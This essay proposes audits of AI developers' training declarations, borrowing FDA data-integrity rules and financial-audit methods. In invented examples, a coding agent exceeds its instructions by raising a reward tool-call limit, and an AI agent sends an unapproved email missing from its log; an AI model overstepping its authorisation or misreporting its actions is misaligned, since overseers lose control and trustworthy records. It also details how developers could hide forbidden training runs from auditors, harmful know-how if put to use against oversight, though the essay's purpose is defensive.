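# Auditing AI training records: what drug-manufacturing data rules and financial auditing can teach

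## What a training declaration claims and how two older regimes check such claims

An audit of AI training records is an outside check on whether a developer has told the truth about how it trained its models. The developer makes its claims in a training declaration, a signed statement of which training jobs it ran and what methods, data and computing power they used. A declaration may also contain denials, such as that no job used a particular training method, and these are harder to check than claims that something happened. Audits of AI training records have little history, but two other fields have decades of practice with records that firms have reason to falsify. American drug manufacturers keep a record of every batch under current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the legally binding production rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Companies listed on American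 stock exchanges have an independent auditor examine their accounts every year.

### Runs, jobs and checkpoints

A language model is a large set of numbers called weights. In a training run, a program repeatedly gives the model data or tasks, measures how far its outputs fall short, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. The computation runs on accelerators, specialised chips that developers install in clusters of hundreds or thousands. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator reserved for one hour.

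Engineers submit each piece of computing work, called a job, to a scheduler, a program that allocates the cluster's chips. The request specifies the code, the number of accelerators and usually an owner and a project, and the scheduler logs when the job starts and stops. A run that lasts weeks may consist of many jobs, because hardware fails and engineers stop to change settings. Each new job continues from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one moment. Developers also start new runs from old checkpoints, so a finished model has a line of earlier checkpoints behind it, and every step in that line should match a job on the list.

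A scheduler's log is good evidence that 64 accelerators were busy for nine days, but much weaker evidence of what they were doing, because whoever submitted the job also described it.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task can be as short as giving one answer to a mathematics problem. Agentic reinforcement learning uses tasks in which the model takes many steps, usually with tools, to reach a goal. For example, a model asked to fix a software bug opens files, edits code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, and it may receive a reward only at the end, if the tests pass. A mathematics problem on which the model may use a calculator three times is a borderline case, so a declaration of "none" needs a written definition of agentic reinforcement learning, perhaps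 a minimum number of steps or tool calls, before anyone can judge whether the declaration is true.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a race in which states and companies make their systems as autonomous as possible and cut back human oversight, until a system without enough safeguards escapes human control. If research showed that some training techniques were much less risky than others, they argue, rival states might want to verify to each other that they were using the safer ones. Agentic reinforcement learning is a natural technique to promise not to use, because it directly rewards a model for long stretches of independent work. But a rival or regulator would have little reason to rely on that promise without a way to check whether the developer has kept it.

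Petrie and colleagues would use hardware to check training declarations, with a tamper-proof enclosure around each chip and an added processor that could sign claims about the chip's use. They are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security. Without such hardware, an outsider has to work largely from the developer's own records, just as drug inspectors and financial auditors work largely from the records of the companies they check.

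### Two ways of checking a firm's records

The law requires drug manufacturers to prepare a record for each batch, with complete information on how they made and controlled it. *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* (1978), in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires the record to include dates, the major equipment used, the specific lots of ingredients and their weights, laboratory results, and the names of the people who performed and checked each significant step. The record must also include the actual yield and the percentage of the theoretical yield, so a reader can compare what went in with what came out.

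The file begins with a copy of the master production record, the standing recipe that the eCFR's *§ 211.186 Master production and control records* requires the manufacturer to prepare for each product and batch size. The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the firm's own quality unit to review and approve the file before the batch leaves the factory.

Under the eCFR's *§ 211.180 General requirements*, firms generally keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires, and a government inspector can read and copy them. FDA interprets this right broadly in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), its nonbinding guidance on binding rules, and counts even an email authorising the release of a batch as a current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) record. Inspectors also routinely ask for papers the firm kept for other purposes, such as shipping records,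 and use them to reconstruct what happened. The statute behind the rules treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacture did not conform to CGMP, so a batch with defective records can be legally adulterated even if every tablet in it is sound.

Financial auditing starts from a claim about the whole year. Management prepares the financial statements and is responsible for them, and an independent private auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the US standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the auditors. Its *AS 1000* (2024), which sets out auditors' general duties, requires auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. Auditors reach it by gathering evidence until the risk of giving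 the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts is appropriately low. The standard does not specify a percentage for "low".

When management presents accounts, it makes several assertions, which the PCAOB's *AS 1105* sorts into categories. Two of these apply directly to training. Existence or occurrence means that the recorded transactions happened, and completeness means that nothing that belongs in the records is missing. A company that wants to look more profitable may invent sales, which makes the occurrence assertion false. A developer that wants to hide a training run instead needs to leave a real job out of the records or make it look like something else.

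The training declaration is modeled on financial accounts. It is a signed statement covering a whole year, on which an outsider can give an opinion. That opinion must be based on records. Companies keep financial books for many reasons besides the audit, but nothing guarantees that a developer's logs will contain what an auditor of training needs. The drug rules are a better model for these records because they require the manufacturer to create the evidence.

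### Honest error and three kinds of falsification

Training records can be wrong without anyone having lied. An engineer may copy last month's configuration file and forget to change the project label, a crash may erase a day of logs, or two teams may read the definition of agentic reinforcement learning differently. Financial auditors distinguish such errors from fraud by intent. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* defines fraud as an intentional act that results in a material misstatement, but the auditor does not rule on whether anyone broke the law. For drug makers, intent matters less at the outset. FDA expects a firm that suspects falsification to investigate it fully, whatever the motive, and to determine how the falsification affected the product, the patients and the reliability of the data.

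The distinction matters to an auditor because a test that catches mistakes may miss a fraud. Someone who mislabels a job by accident leaves the code, checkpoints and emails unchanged, so any of these may reveal the mistake, but someone who does it on purpose will try to make them match the label. The PCAOB warns that managers can override controls that appear to be working and can direct their staff to help, and that several employees may give the auditor the same misleading explanation. It also notes that auditors rarely authenticate documents and aren't trained as experts in doing so. A missing contract or a ledger that doesn't balance can be a sign of fraud, but it often has an innocent cause.

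According to the PCAOB, three conditions are generally present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for those involved to rationalise the act. All three could easily arise at an AI developer. The developer has an incentive if the forbidden method produces a better model than the permitted ones, and the engineers who would use it have an opportunity if they also administer the logs. Because "agentic" is vague, a team could rationalise using the method by persuading itself that its forty-step tasks were not really agentic. Managers who misstate accounts may similarly tell themselves that they have adopted "an aggressive rather than indefensible interpretation of complex accounting rules".

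Falsified training records fall into three kinds, and each has a counterpart in the older fields.

Omission means leaving work off the list. The accounting equivalent is a purchase that a company never enters in its books, so that it appears to owe less than it does. To prevent one kind of omission, the FDA forbids laboratories to write data on loose paper that they discard after copying the figures into a notebook.

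A mislabelled record lists work under a false description, such as an agentic run logged as an evaluation of a finished model. Drug laboratories can mislabel tests in an equivalent way. Before testing a product, a technician checks that the instrument works, normally with a standard solution. The FDA has cited firms in warning letters for using actual product samples in these checks, which can hide testing sample after sample until one passes.

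An altered record was true when first made, but someone changed it later. In chromatography, which separates a substance into its components and plots them as peaks, an analyst can reprocess the stored data with a different baseline so that a peak looks smaller. To address this, the FDA requires the laboratory to keep every version, with a log of the changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer owns 1,200 accelerators. It declares that in one year it ran 2,000 jobs on them, using 10 million accelerator-hours, and that none of the jobs was agentic reinforcement learning. In fact, it did one such run, which used about 100,000 accelerator-hours. For simplicity, the run is a single job. All the figures are illustrative.

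| | Declared | True, if the run was mislabelled | True, if the run was omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,001 |
| Accelerator-hours | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Hours of agentic reinforcement learning | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A year has 8,760 hours, so 1,200 accelerators can supply at most about 10.5 million accelerator-hours. The declared total is 95 per cent of that maximum, which leaves enough room for the hidden run. The run is twenty times the size of the average job, which uses 5,000 accelerator-hours, yet it would occupy the whole cluster for only three and a half days, or 100 of the accelerators for about six weeks.

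The example needs two versions because they call for different tests. If the developer mislabelled the run, it is still one of the 2,000 jobs on the list, and an auditor who picks it and looks hard enough may see what it was. An auditor cannot find an omitted run by testing the list. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on audit sampling, makes the same point about unpaid bills. To find bills missing from the records, an auditor has to sample a source that would include them, such as later cash payments, instead of the recorded bills. Alteration does not need a third version. Changing a label later produces the mislabelled case, and deleting an entry produces the omitted one, except that a true entry once existed and a copy may survive.

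Financial auditors accept small misstatements, up to a limit that depends on what would be material to the reader of the accounts. The PCAOB gives the example of a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, or 5 per cent, on a balance of $1 million. This practice does not suit the training example, because the hidden run is 1 per cent of the declared hours and would fall within that tolerance, although it makes the developer's central claim false. An auditor of training records would have to set the tolerance by the size of run that the rule is meant to forbid.

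### The case for borrowing, and the case against

The argument for borrowing from these fields rests mostly on similarity. In each field a firm knows what it did, outsiders must rely on its account, and the firm may gain by distorting it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, took this view of accounting in a report on AI accountability. Its chapter *Financial Assurance* (2024) presents financial auditing as an obvious model and judges its structure "relatively effective", while acknowledging critics. NTIA does not support that judgment with a measurement, and some of the warmest support it quotes came from PwC, an accounting firm that sells audits. The drug rules also give reason for caution. FDA issued its guidance in 2018 because inspections were finding more lapses in data integrity, some forty years after the batch-record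 rule took its present form. Whether falsification was growing or inspectors had become better at finding it, the rule alone had not prevented it.

The most careful argument against copying drug regulation comes from Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?* Their target is approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions which AI may not meet:

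- The regulator of drugs can say what the regulated thing is, namely a molecule. An AI system changes when someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on a narrower task) or embeds it in new software, and it is unclear when it has become a new product.
- Drug regulators know most of the harms to look for, liver damage for instance, and can estimate their frequency in large samples. For AI some harms may have no calculable probability, and others nobody has yet imagined.
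- Drug trials are hard to hide, and many institutions watch them. AI developers share little, document unevenly, and may not record some of their internal testing at all.
- A firm can hardly sell an unapproved drug unnoticed on the main market. Unreported AI development could continue at home or move abroad, although the computing power that large runs need may make them visible to the companies that supply it.

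Carpenter and Ezell add that oversight is imperfect even for drugs. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. They conclude only that the conditions for approval of AI models may not exist yet, not that approval is impossible.

Much of this does not apply to rules about records. An auditor of a training declaration has to decide whether a described event took place, not whether a model is safe or how likely an unprecedented harm is. The auditor also doesn't need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the unit being audited is the training job, and fine-tuning counts as one. Carpenter and Ezell themselves point out that governments can require audits and disclosure without requiring approval. The history of drug law supports their point. The Pure Food and Drugs Act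 of 1906 gave the federal government power to inspect drugs on the market and remove them, and review before sale came only in the 1930s.

The objections about visibility and enforcement still hold. A record-keeping rule binds only developers that the authorities know of, and leaving a training run out of the records is unreported development on a small scale. Both older regimes also operate under a single government that can compel and punish. Rival states have no such authority above them, and Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find an inspector whom all the major powers would trust. Borrowing from these regimes therefore looks far more promising for a national regulator than for a treaty.

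Carpenter and Ezell observe that a regulator's power to set rules for testing depends heavily on its power to refuse approval. A drug company follows the FDA's rules partly because its future profits depend on products the agency has yet to authorise. CGMP requires a smaller approval step inside the factory, where no batch may leave until the quality unit has approved its record. A training job has no equivalent step, and an engineer can load the resulting checkpoint into the next job within minutes. A developer could add one by barring further use of any checkpoint until someone outside the team had reviewed the record of the job that produced it. Otherwise, the incentive to keep true records has to come from the chance of detection and the penalty that follows.

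## Writing the record: what to log, when, and under whose name

An auditor can show that a developer's record is false only if the record is detailed enough to contradict other evidence, such as another log or a saved checkpoint. Drug makers must record that detail as they work. The FDA summarizes its expectations with the acronym ALCOA: a record should be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate. These requirements appear in different sections of Part 211 of the federal drug regulations, the CGMP rules for finished medicines. Part 11 adds rules for electronic records and signatures.

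### Five tests of a sound record

A record is attributable if it shows which person did the work. Part 211 requires names in the batch record, as well as controls so that only authorised staff can change production records or enter laboratory data. The FDA therefore objects to shared logins. If four analysts use one account, nobody can tell from the log which of them deleted a result. Staff may share a read-only account to view data, but not to check a colleague's work, because the check must also be attributable. Under Part 11, an electronic signature can replace a handwritten one if the firm's controls identify the signer and tie the signature securely to the record.

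Firms still make basic mistakes with passwords. *Experts offer advice on avoiding common warning letter citations* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports on a webinar at which Eric Good, a compliance director at the consultancy ProPharma, recalled an inspection where a firm was reprimanded for a sticker on a computer that gave the password. AI developers create a similar weakness if their engineers submit jobs through a shared service account. A training record needs the personal login of whoever submitted the job, and another for whoever approved it.

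The FDA bases its legibility requirement on § 211.180(e), which requires firms to keep records in a state that lets them use the data for a yearly review of each product. Legibility used to depend on handwriting, but for electronic data it depends on metadata, the contextual information that gives an entry its meaning. The agency's example is the number 23, which is useless without the unit "mg". Metadata also include the time of the test, the analyst's user ID and the instrument used, and the firm must keep whatever someone would need to reconstruct the activity. The abuse to prevent is a record that no outsider can interpret, such as a training log with the entry "mode: 7" when the developer hasn't kept the version of the code that defines mode 7.

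Part 211 also requires firms to document work "at the time of performance". Without that rule an analyst could wait for the result before deciding what to write down. When an analyst injects a series of samples into a chromatography instrument, the FDA expects the software to save the data after each injection instead of at the end of the series. The software should also save data from aborted injections, which the firm should investigate and justify.

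For a training job, this means the engineer states the method, data and purpose when submitting it, before anyone has seen a result. The training program then saves its measurements as it runs. If the job crashes or an engineer stops it, the team keeps the record and adds the reason. If the team instead filled in the method, data and purpose at the end of the year, it could describe each job to fit the declaration.

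Sections 211.180 and 211.194(a) require manufacturers to keep originals or true copies, which is harder with electronic data than with paper. The FDA distinguishes static records, such as a printout, from dynamic ones, which a user can reprocess. A printout from an infrared spectrometer doesn't replace the electronic file, partly because it may not show the full spectrum and so may leave out a contaminant. A PDF of a training curve has the same defect. Someone chose how heavily to smooth the curve, and heavy smoothing can hide an unusual day, so the developer has to keep the underlying measurements.

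Regulators can cite a company for discarding an original record, even by accident. At another inspection that Good attended, Eglovitch reports, investigators found a raw data report in the shredding bin. The company had thrown it there by mistake but still received a warning letter citing data integrity violations.

Checkpoints are hard to keep as records because they are large and developers routinely overwrite old ones. A temporary copy made in case of a crash does not count as a backup under the drug rules. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a selection of checkpoints in full and a hash of every one. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. Auditors can use it to confirm that a surviving copy is the checkpoint in the record, but they cannot rebuild a deleted checkpoint from it.

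Accuracy requires checks on the software as well as on the people. Part 211 requires firms to check computer output. The FDA adds that a firm must validate each workflow for its intended use, because software can meet its own specifications and still generate a master production record with a wrong calculation. Similarly, a program that counts a model's tool calls might miss calls that the model makes from inside a script it has written. The developer can test for this by running a small job with a known number of calls and comparing that number with the log. An auditor can ask to see that test or repeat it.

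### Who can change the record, and who checks the changes

The FDA relies on audit trails to protect existing records. An audit trail is a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped log that lets a reader reconstruct how a record was created, changed or deleted. Some audit trails track changes to data, such as a new setting and the value it replaced. Others track activity on the system, such as attempts to gain access or to rename or delete a file.

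An audit trail is useful only if someone reads it. The FDA expects the person who reviews a record to review its audit trail too, and compares this to looking at the crossings-out on a paper form. Where the regulations require a review after each significant step or before the firm releases a batch, the audit trail follows the same schedule. For other records, the firm can decide how often to review the audit trail based on the risk.

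The FDA also recommends that system administrators, who can alter files and settings, be independent of the people responsible for the content. The law requires manufacturers to restrict changes to authorised staff, but it doesn't require this separation. For an AI developer, the separation may matter more than the restriction, because an engineer who also administers the logs can alter both a record and its audit trail. The developer should give another team control of the log storage and keep a dated list of who could change what.

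Auditors could examine such controls before they look at individual jobs. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that core logging and access controls change more slowly than models, so assurance about them lasts longer. They also expect ordinary IT auditors' skills to transfer well. These are judgments about a function that AI companies have yet to build, but they are consistent with drug inspections, where an inspector can find a shared password without understanding the chemistry.

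### Testing into compliance

A record can pass all of these tests and still mislead, if the firm chose it from among several. One version is the disguised retesting in drug laboratories, which the FDA calls "testing into compliance". Suppose a tablet must contain at least 95 per cent of the labelled dose, and a batch really averages 94 per cent. Individual measurements vary a little, so about one test in five comes out above the limit. The figures are illustrative. An analyst could then proceed as follows:

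1. Before the official series of tests, the analyst injects a sample from the batch under a file name such as "equilibration", as if to warm up the instrument.
2. The result is 93.8 per cent. The analyst prepares another sample and tries again, still under a trial name.
3. A later sample gives 95.2 per cent. The analyst injects it again in the official series, and it passes.
4. The trial files stay in a separate folder or disappear, and the quality unit releases the batch on a record that shows one test and one pass.

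If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The official result is a real measurement, but reporting it without the failures is deceptive.

The FDA prevents this by setting conditions on trial injections. If a firm uses an actual sample instead of the usual standard solution, the sample must be well characterised and come from a different batch, and the firm must follow a written procedure. The firm must also keep all data, including failures and obvious errors. It may set aside a failing result only with a documented scientific justification, and the quality unit still receives the original result with the investigation report.

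A developer that keeps only the runs that suit its declaration does something similar. For example, a team could submit six short jobs as "environment tests" in a part of the cluster that deletes its logs every month. Each job trains the model with reinforcement learning on forty-step tasks, and the team saves transcripts of the successful attempts. The team then goes back to the original checkpoint and trains the model to imitate those transcripts, without any reward. If it declares only this last job, its declaration of no agentic reinforcement learning is false even though every field in the job's record is true.

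The discarded runs do more damage in AI training than in the drug laboratory. A hidden drug test spoils the evidence about the tablets without changing them, but a hidden training job may itself break the promise, and what the model learned in it reaches the final product through the transcripts. Auditors would see this in the record of the last job if developers had to list there which job produced each part of the training data. Developers could also borrow the different-batch rule. Engineers need to test new training tasks, but they could use a small stand-in model whose weights and outputs must never be used in another job.

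### The complete record of one job

In this example, a fine-tuning job uses reinforcement learning to improve a model at mathematics, with a calculator as the only tool. In its declaration, the developer counts a job as agentic if a task allows more than ten tool calls. The reward configuration is the file that sets how the training program scores an attempt and how many tool calls an attempt may use. The program rereads the file before each batch of problems. The job and all the figures are invented.

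| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job and purpose | Job 417, improve answers to mathematics problems; stated on 2 March, before the start |
| Method | Reinforcement learning, calculator allowed |
| Submitted and approved by | Engineer A; approved by Engineer B, each under a personal login |
| Code | Hash of the exact version, with a copy in the archive |
| Starting checkpoint | Hash, and the number of the job that produced it |
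| Data | Hash of a set of 40,000 problems, with its source; no part generated by another job |
| Reward configuration | Version 1 at the start, with a link to the change history |
| Computing power | 64 accelerators from 09:00 on 3 March to 09:00 on 12 March, or 13,824 accelerator-hours |
| Running measurements | Average score, length and number of tool calls per attempt, saved throughout |
| Interruptions | One hardware failure on 5 March; restarted from the last checkpoint |
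| Outputs | 18 checkpoints, one every twelve hours, each with its hash and the configuration version then in force |
| Review | Engineer C, from another team, on 13 March |

Most of these entries come from software. People have to supply the purpose, the approval and the review. The history of the reward configuration is a separate log:

| Version | Time | Changed by | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
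| 1 | 2 March, 16:30 | Engineer A | One point for a correct answer; at most 3 tool calls | Initial settings |
| 2 | 4 March, 11:05 | Engineer A | Accept "1/2" where the answer key has "0.5" | Correct answers were losing points |
| 3 | 7 March, 22:10 | Coding agent, session 88, authorised by Engineer A | Limit raised to 40 tool calls; model may run its own programs | Scores had stopped rising |
| 4 | 9 March, 15:10 | Coding agent, session 88, authorised by Engineer A | Settings of version 2 restored | Return to default |

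The final configuration file shows a limit of three tool calls and no earlier value. The auditor can see from the history that the limit was 40 for 41 hours, or 2,624 accelerator-hours, about 19 per cent of the job. During those hours, the job was agentic by the developer's own definition.

The other fields make the episode hard to erase. Suppose Engineer A deleted versions 3 and 4 from the history. Three checkpoints saved in that period would still point to a version 3 that no longer existed. The running measurements would show the average attempt rising from two tool calls to perhaps 23, then falling back to two. To hide the change, Engineer A would have to alter several records consistently, and under the FDA's advice on administrators, Engineer A would not have permission to alter some of them.

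### When a log becomes a regulated record

CGMP applies to routine production, where a manufacturer makes the same product many times from a standing recipe and can specify in advance what a complete record contains. Training is closer to research. Engineers try many settings and abandon most of them, often within hours. They would resist a rule that demanded a full file for every attempt, and would probably keep those files carelessly. So the rule has to specify when an ordinary log becomes evidence that the developer may not discard.

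The FDA treats factory data as a CGMP record from the moment someone generates them to satisfy a CGMP requirement, so the firm can't look at a result before deciding whether it counts. Part 58 of the federal regulations, on good laboratory practice, covers laboratory studies meant to determine whether a product is safe, but not basic exploratory studies of whether a substance has any potential use. Studies under Part 58 follow a written protocol, as do clinical trials, where the protocol sets out the design before the first patient enrols. European regulators are still working on an annex on computerised systems in clinical practice. They expected a mature draft late in 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of one of its data groups.

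Training rules could borrow the protocol by requiring developers to state a job's purpose and method before it starts. Copying the exemption for exploration would be a mistake. Unlike an exploratory study of a chemical, which doesn't become part of the medicine, an exploratory checkpoint can become the starting point of next month's product. A developer with something to hide could also call almost any job exploratory.

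A cleaner trigger is the scheduler's allocation of accelerators, which happens before anyone knows how a job will turn out. The record would begin then, whatever the job's purpose. Software could fill in the automatic fields for every job, and the developer would add a human reviewer only for jobs above some size. At an hour per job, reviewing all 2,000 jobs in the earlier example would take one person about a year. A company with 1,200 accelerators can afford that, but a larger developer may run many times more jobs, most of them trivial.

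A developer could evade a size threshold by splitting the hidden run of 100,000 accelerator-hours into 200 jobs of 500 hours, each continuing from the previous job's checkpoint. The threshold should therefore apply to the total accelerator-hours across a chain of checkpoints, which the developer can compute only if small jobs also have records. Abandoned jobs could get lighter treatment than the FDA gives aborted injections. Most would need only a one-line explanation, but a job would need a proper investigation if a checkpoint, transcript or dataset from it survived.

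### Signing for the work of AI agents

AI agents now write much of the code at AI developers and launch jobs, but the drug rules on attribution are written for work done by people. An agent that uses an engineer's login creates the same problem as a shared account. The log lists changes under her name that she may never have seen, and she can later deny making changes that were hers. Each agent session therefore needs its own identity in the log, along with the model version, its permissions and the name of the person who authorised it.

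That person should sign, since an agent cannot answer to a regulator, and the signature must state what the person is vouching for. In the example, Engineer A authorised session 88, but the history does not show whether anyone read version 3 before it took effect. A signature for "authorised the agent to fix scoring errors" would be accurate and would also show that the agent had exceeded its instructions. A person should have to approve each specific change to settings on which the declaration depends, such as the limit on tool calls, before the change takes effect. The original record is the system's log of the agent's commands, not the agent's own summary of its work, and the agent should not have permission to edit that log.

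European drug regulators are rewriting their rules on these subjects. The drafts include Chapter 4 of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, on documentation, Annex 11, on computerised systems, and a new Annex 22, on AI. The European Commission consulted on all three from July to October 2025, and the latest available reports still described them as drafts. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported in April that regulators had finished reviewing comments on Chapter 4 and Annex 22 but had about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 left to review. Slides from the Irish regulator, HPRA (2026), listed Chapter 4 and Annex 11 as drafts in late May. In June the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected to publish Annex 22 early in 2027, and it was still a consultation draft in November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human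 Oversight Of AI*.

The drafts of Chapter 4 and Annex 11 mostly extend principles that the FDA already applies. According to the Commission's summary, quoted in RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*, documents in any form, including video and audio, must stay complete and readable throughout their life. ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* lists several additions on access: users would get the minimum access their role requires, managers would review access rights regularly, and firms would need searchable logs of who logged in and in what role. Those requirements would suit AI agents well, because an agent with narrow permissions can do less harm to a record.

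The draft Annex 22 applies more directly to AI. It covers models in critical uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". On a natural reading, that would prevent a drug maker from letting a language-model agent write entries in a batch record unsupervised. The exclusion may not survive, because EMA reported support in the consultation for allowing such models and held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026.

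AI developers could hardly adopt the exclusion, but two other clauses in the draft would help them. Under clause 3.3, a firm that has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision must include that person's responsibility in the description of the model's use, and monitor the person's performance as it would any other manual process. Clause 10.5 also requires the firm to keep records of the person's reviews, which may have to cover every output. Both clauses concern models that advise a person. The case for a named and monitored reviewer is stronger when an agent launches a job on its own.

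Human review can also fail without anyone being careless. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool that rated the seriousness of deviations from procedure at its factories. The quality team approved every rating because each one looked reasonable. When the firm compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site had never received a "high". The tool had learned from a factory making sterile products and relied on words that a packaging site seldom used. An engineer who approves forty agent-written changes a day is in the same position as the quality team. Someone should also review the changes in bulk, for instance by looking at every time an agent raised a limit in the past year.

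### What a signed training record proves

Software can already produce and sign some of this record automatically. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that issues an "AI bill of materials", a structured list of what went into a model. An engineer uploads a dataset, a base model and settings. The platform runs the training in an isolated container and records the inputs, settings, software environment and results. It then hashes every file and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the platform signed the list and that nobody has altered it since. They can also hash a file to check that it matches the one listed.

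In their tests, training took between 13 and 231 seconds, and producing the record took about 0.4 seconds regardless of the length of training. They used one computer with a consumer graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about a cluster of 1,200 accelerators, although hashing and signing should still take little time compared with training.

The platform's guarantees depend on preventing engineers from running their own code on it. Vandendriessche and colleagues explain that an engineer who could run arbitrary code during training could falsify the record. Engineers can run only approved workflows, which so far cover classification and regression in one software framework, TensorFlow. Frontier developers constantly write new training code, and reinforcement learning with tools is far outside the approved workflows.

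Other projects use hardware to relax that restriction. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe Atlas and Laminator, which rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify which program it is running. AICert uses a security chip to link the settings, data and resulting weights of a fine-tuning job, but it supports only a predefined software package and shows the run only in coarse detail. Trusted execution environments have a history of vulnerabilities, and the hardware adds cost and makes users dependent on particular suppliers.

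A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed this exact file, not that its contents are true. Vandendriessche and colleagues concede that a poisoned dataset passes if it is in the correct format, because their platform doesn't check quality or intent. A platform that accepted an engineer's own description of a job would sign it whether it said "evaluation" or "agentic reinforcement learning".

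AIBoMGen hashes and signs after training ends, whereas the FDA wants laboratories to save data at each step. A similar tool that let engineers change settings during a run, but signed only the final files, would produce a valid signature for version 4 of the reward configuration and no record of version 3. A run that lasts weeks needs a signature at every checkpoint and every change of settings. It also needs a link from each job's record to the previous one, which Vandendriessche and colleagues leave to future work.

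AIBoMGen signs records with a single key that belongs to the platform, which is meant to be a neutral third party, possibly backed by a government consumer agency. A frontier developer is unlikely to train its best model on someone else's platform. If it runs the platform itself, it holds the key and can sign any record, including one it has fabricated and backdated. The developer could partly address this by sending hashes of each day's records to an outsider, who would learn almost nothing about the training but could later prove that a record had changed or had not existed on its stated date. The developer could still send hashes of records that were false from the start, and a job that never went through the platform would have no record to hash.

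## Checking that no run is missing

Auditors test lists in two directions. To check that recorded items are real, they go from the list to the evidence, for instance by picking a sale from the books and looking for the delivery note. To check that nothing is missing, they go from the evidence to the list, for instance by picking a delivery from a supplier and looking for the bill in the books. In the running example, an auditor might find the omitted run by starting from a saved checkpoint, a cloud bill or an email about a training run, and checking whether that run is on the list.

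### Intact records can be incomplete

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why signatures don't reveal missing entries. In an invented case, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its AI agent sent outside the firm in March. The agent keeps a signed log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, and the log passes verification. It lists three such emails, but the mail gateway, which a different team runs, recorded four. Verification shows that the three entries are authentic but can't show that a fourth is missing.

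Two different histories of the same month can produce identical signed logs. In one, the agent sent only approved emails. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log cannot tell the two apart, so a conclusion that the agent sent only approved emails would be wrong in the second case. For the same reason, a developer's own logs cannot establish that it did no agentic reinforcement learning, however well it protects them. A single authenticated exception can refute such a claim, but supporting it requires an independent source that would have shown any exception.

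Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on the logs that an agent's controlling software keeps about itself. They introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the software's own log detected none, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The test was small and used a different kind of record, but the result is what one would expect if the argument is right.

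The argument assumes that the independent source is accurate and that the audited firm cannot forge it. Neither is safe to assume when the firm has a strong reason to cheat.

### Counting forms and weighing materials

Drug makers can detect some missing records by counting. In its data-integrity guidance, the FDA suggests that firms issue blank forms in numbered sets and account for every form afterwards. If the quality unit hands out 50 forms, it should get 50 back, including the spoiled ones, with a written reason for each replacement. An analyst who dislikes a result therefore cannot start again on a new form unnoticed. Bound notebooks with numbered pages work the same way, because a torn-out page leaves a gap in the numbering.

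A scheduler can number jobs in sequence, and an auditor can ask for the record of every job between the first number and the last. A deleted job would leave a gap. But this check would miss a program that an engineer starts by logging in to a machine directly, because the scheduler never gives it a number. Numbered forms in a drug lab have the same weakness, since an analyst can record results on plain paper instead.

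Yields provide a physical check. A drug's master production record states the theoretical yield and the highest and lowest percentages of it that the firm will accept without investigating. Under § 211.192, the firm must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, including a yield outside those limits, even if the batch has already left the factory.

As an illustration, suppose 100 kilograms of powder should make 200,000 tablets of 500 milligrams, and the firm accepts yields from 97 to 101 per cent. A normal batch gives 198,000 tablets, or 99 per cent. If someone diverts 10,000 of them, the firm records only 188,000, or 94 per cent, and has to explain the difference. The thief could hide the loss by adding 5 kilograms of unrecorded powder, but then the storeroom would be 5 kilograms short, or a supplier would have an invoice for powder that the factory never recorded. Each attempt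 to hide the discrepancy moves it to another record, and eventually to one kept by someone outside the firm.

An auditor can balance accelerator-hours in a similar way. In the running example, the half-million hours between the declared total and the cluster's maximum should consist of idle time, repairs and restarts. The developer could pass off the hidden run as idle time, so the auditor needs outside evidence that the chips were idle.

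### Asking a third party directly

Financial auditors get much of their outside evidence by confirmation, which means writing to someone who knows the fact independently, such as a bank. According to the PCAOB (2023), American auditors have had to confirm customers' debts since 1939. The profession adopted that rule after the McKesson & Robbins fraud, in which the company reported false inventories and customer debts. Its auditors had not used confirmation and missed the false entries.

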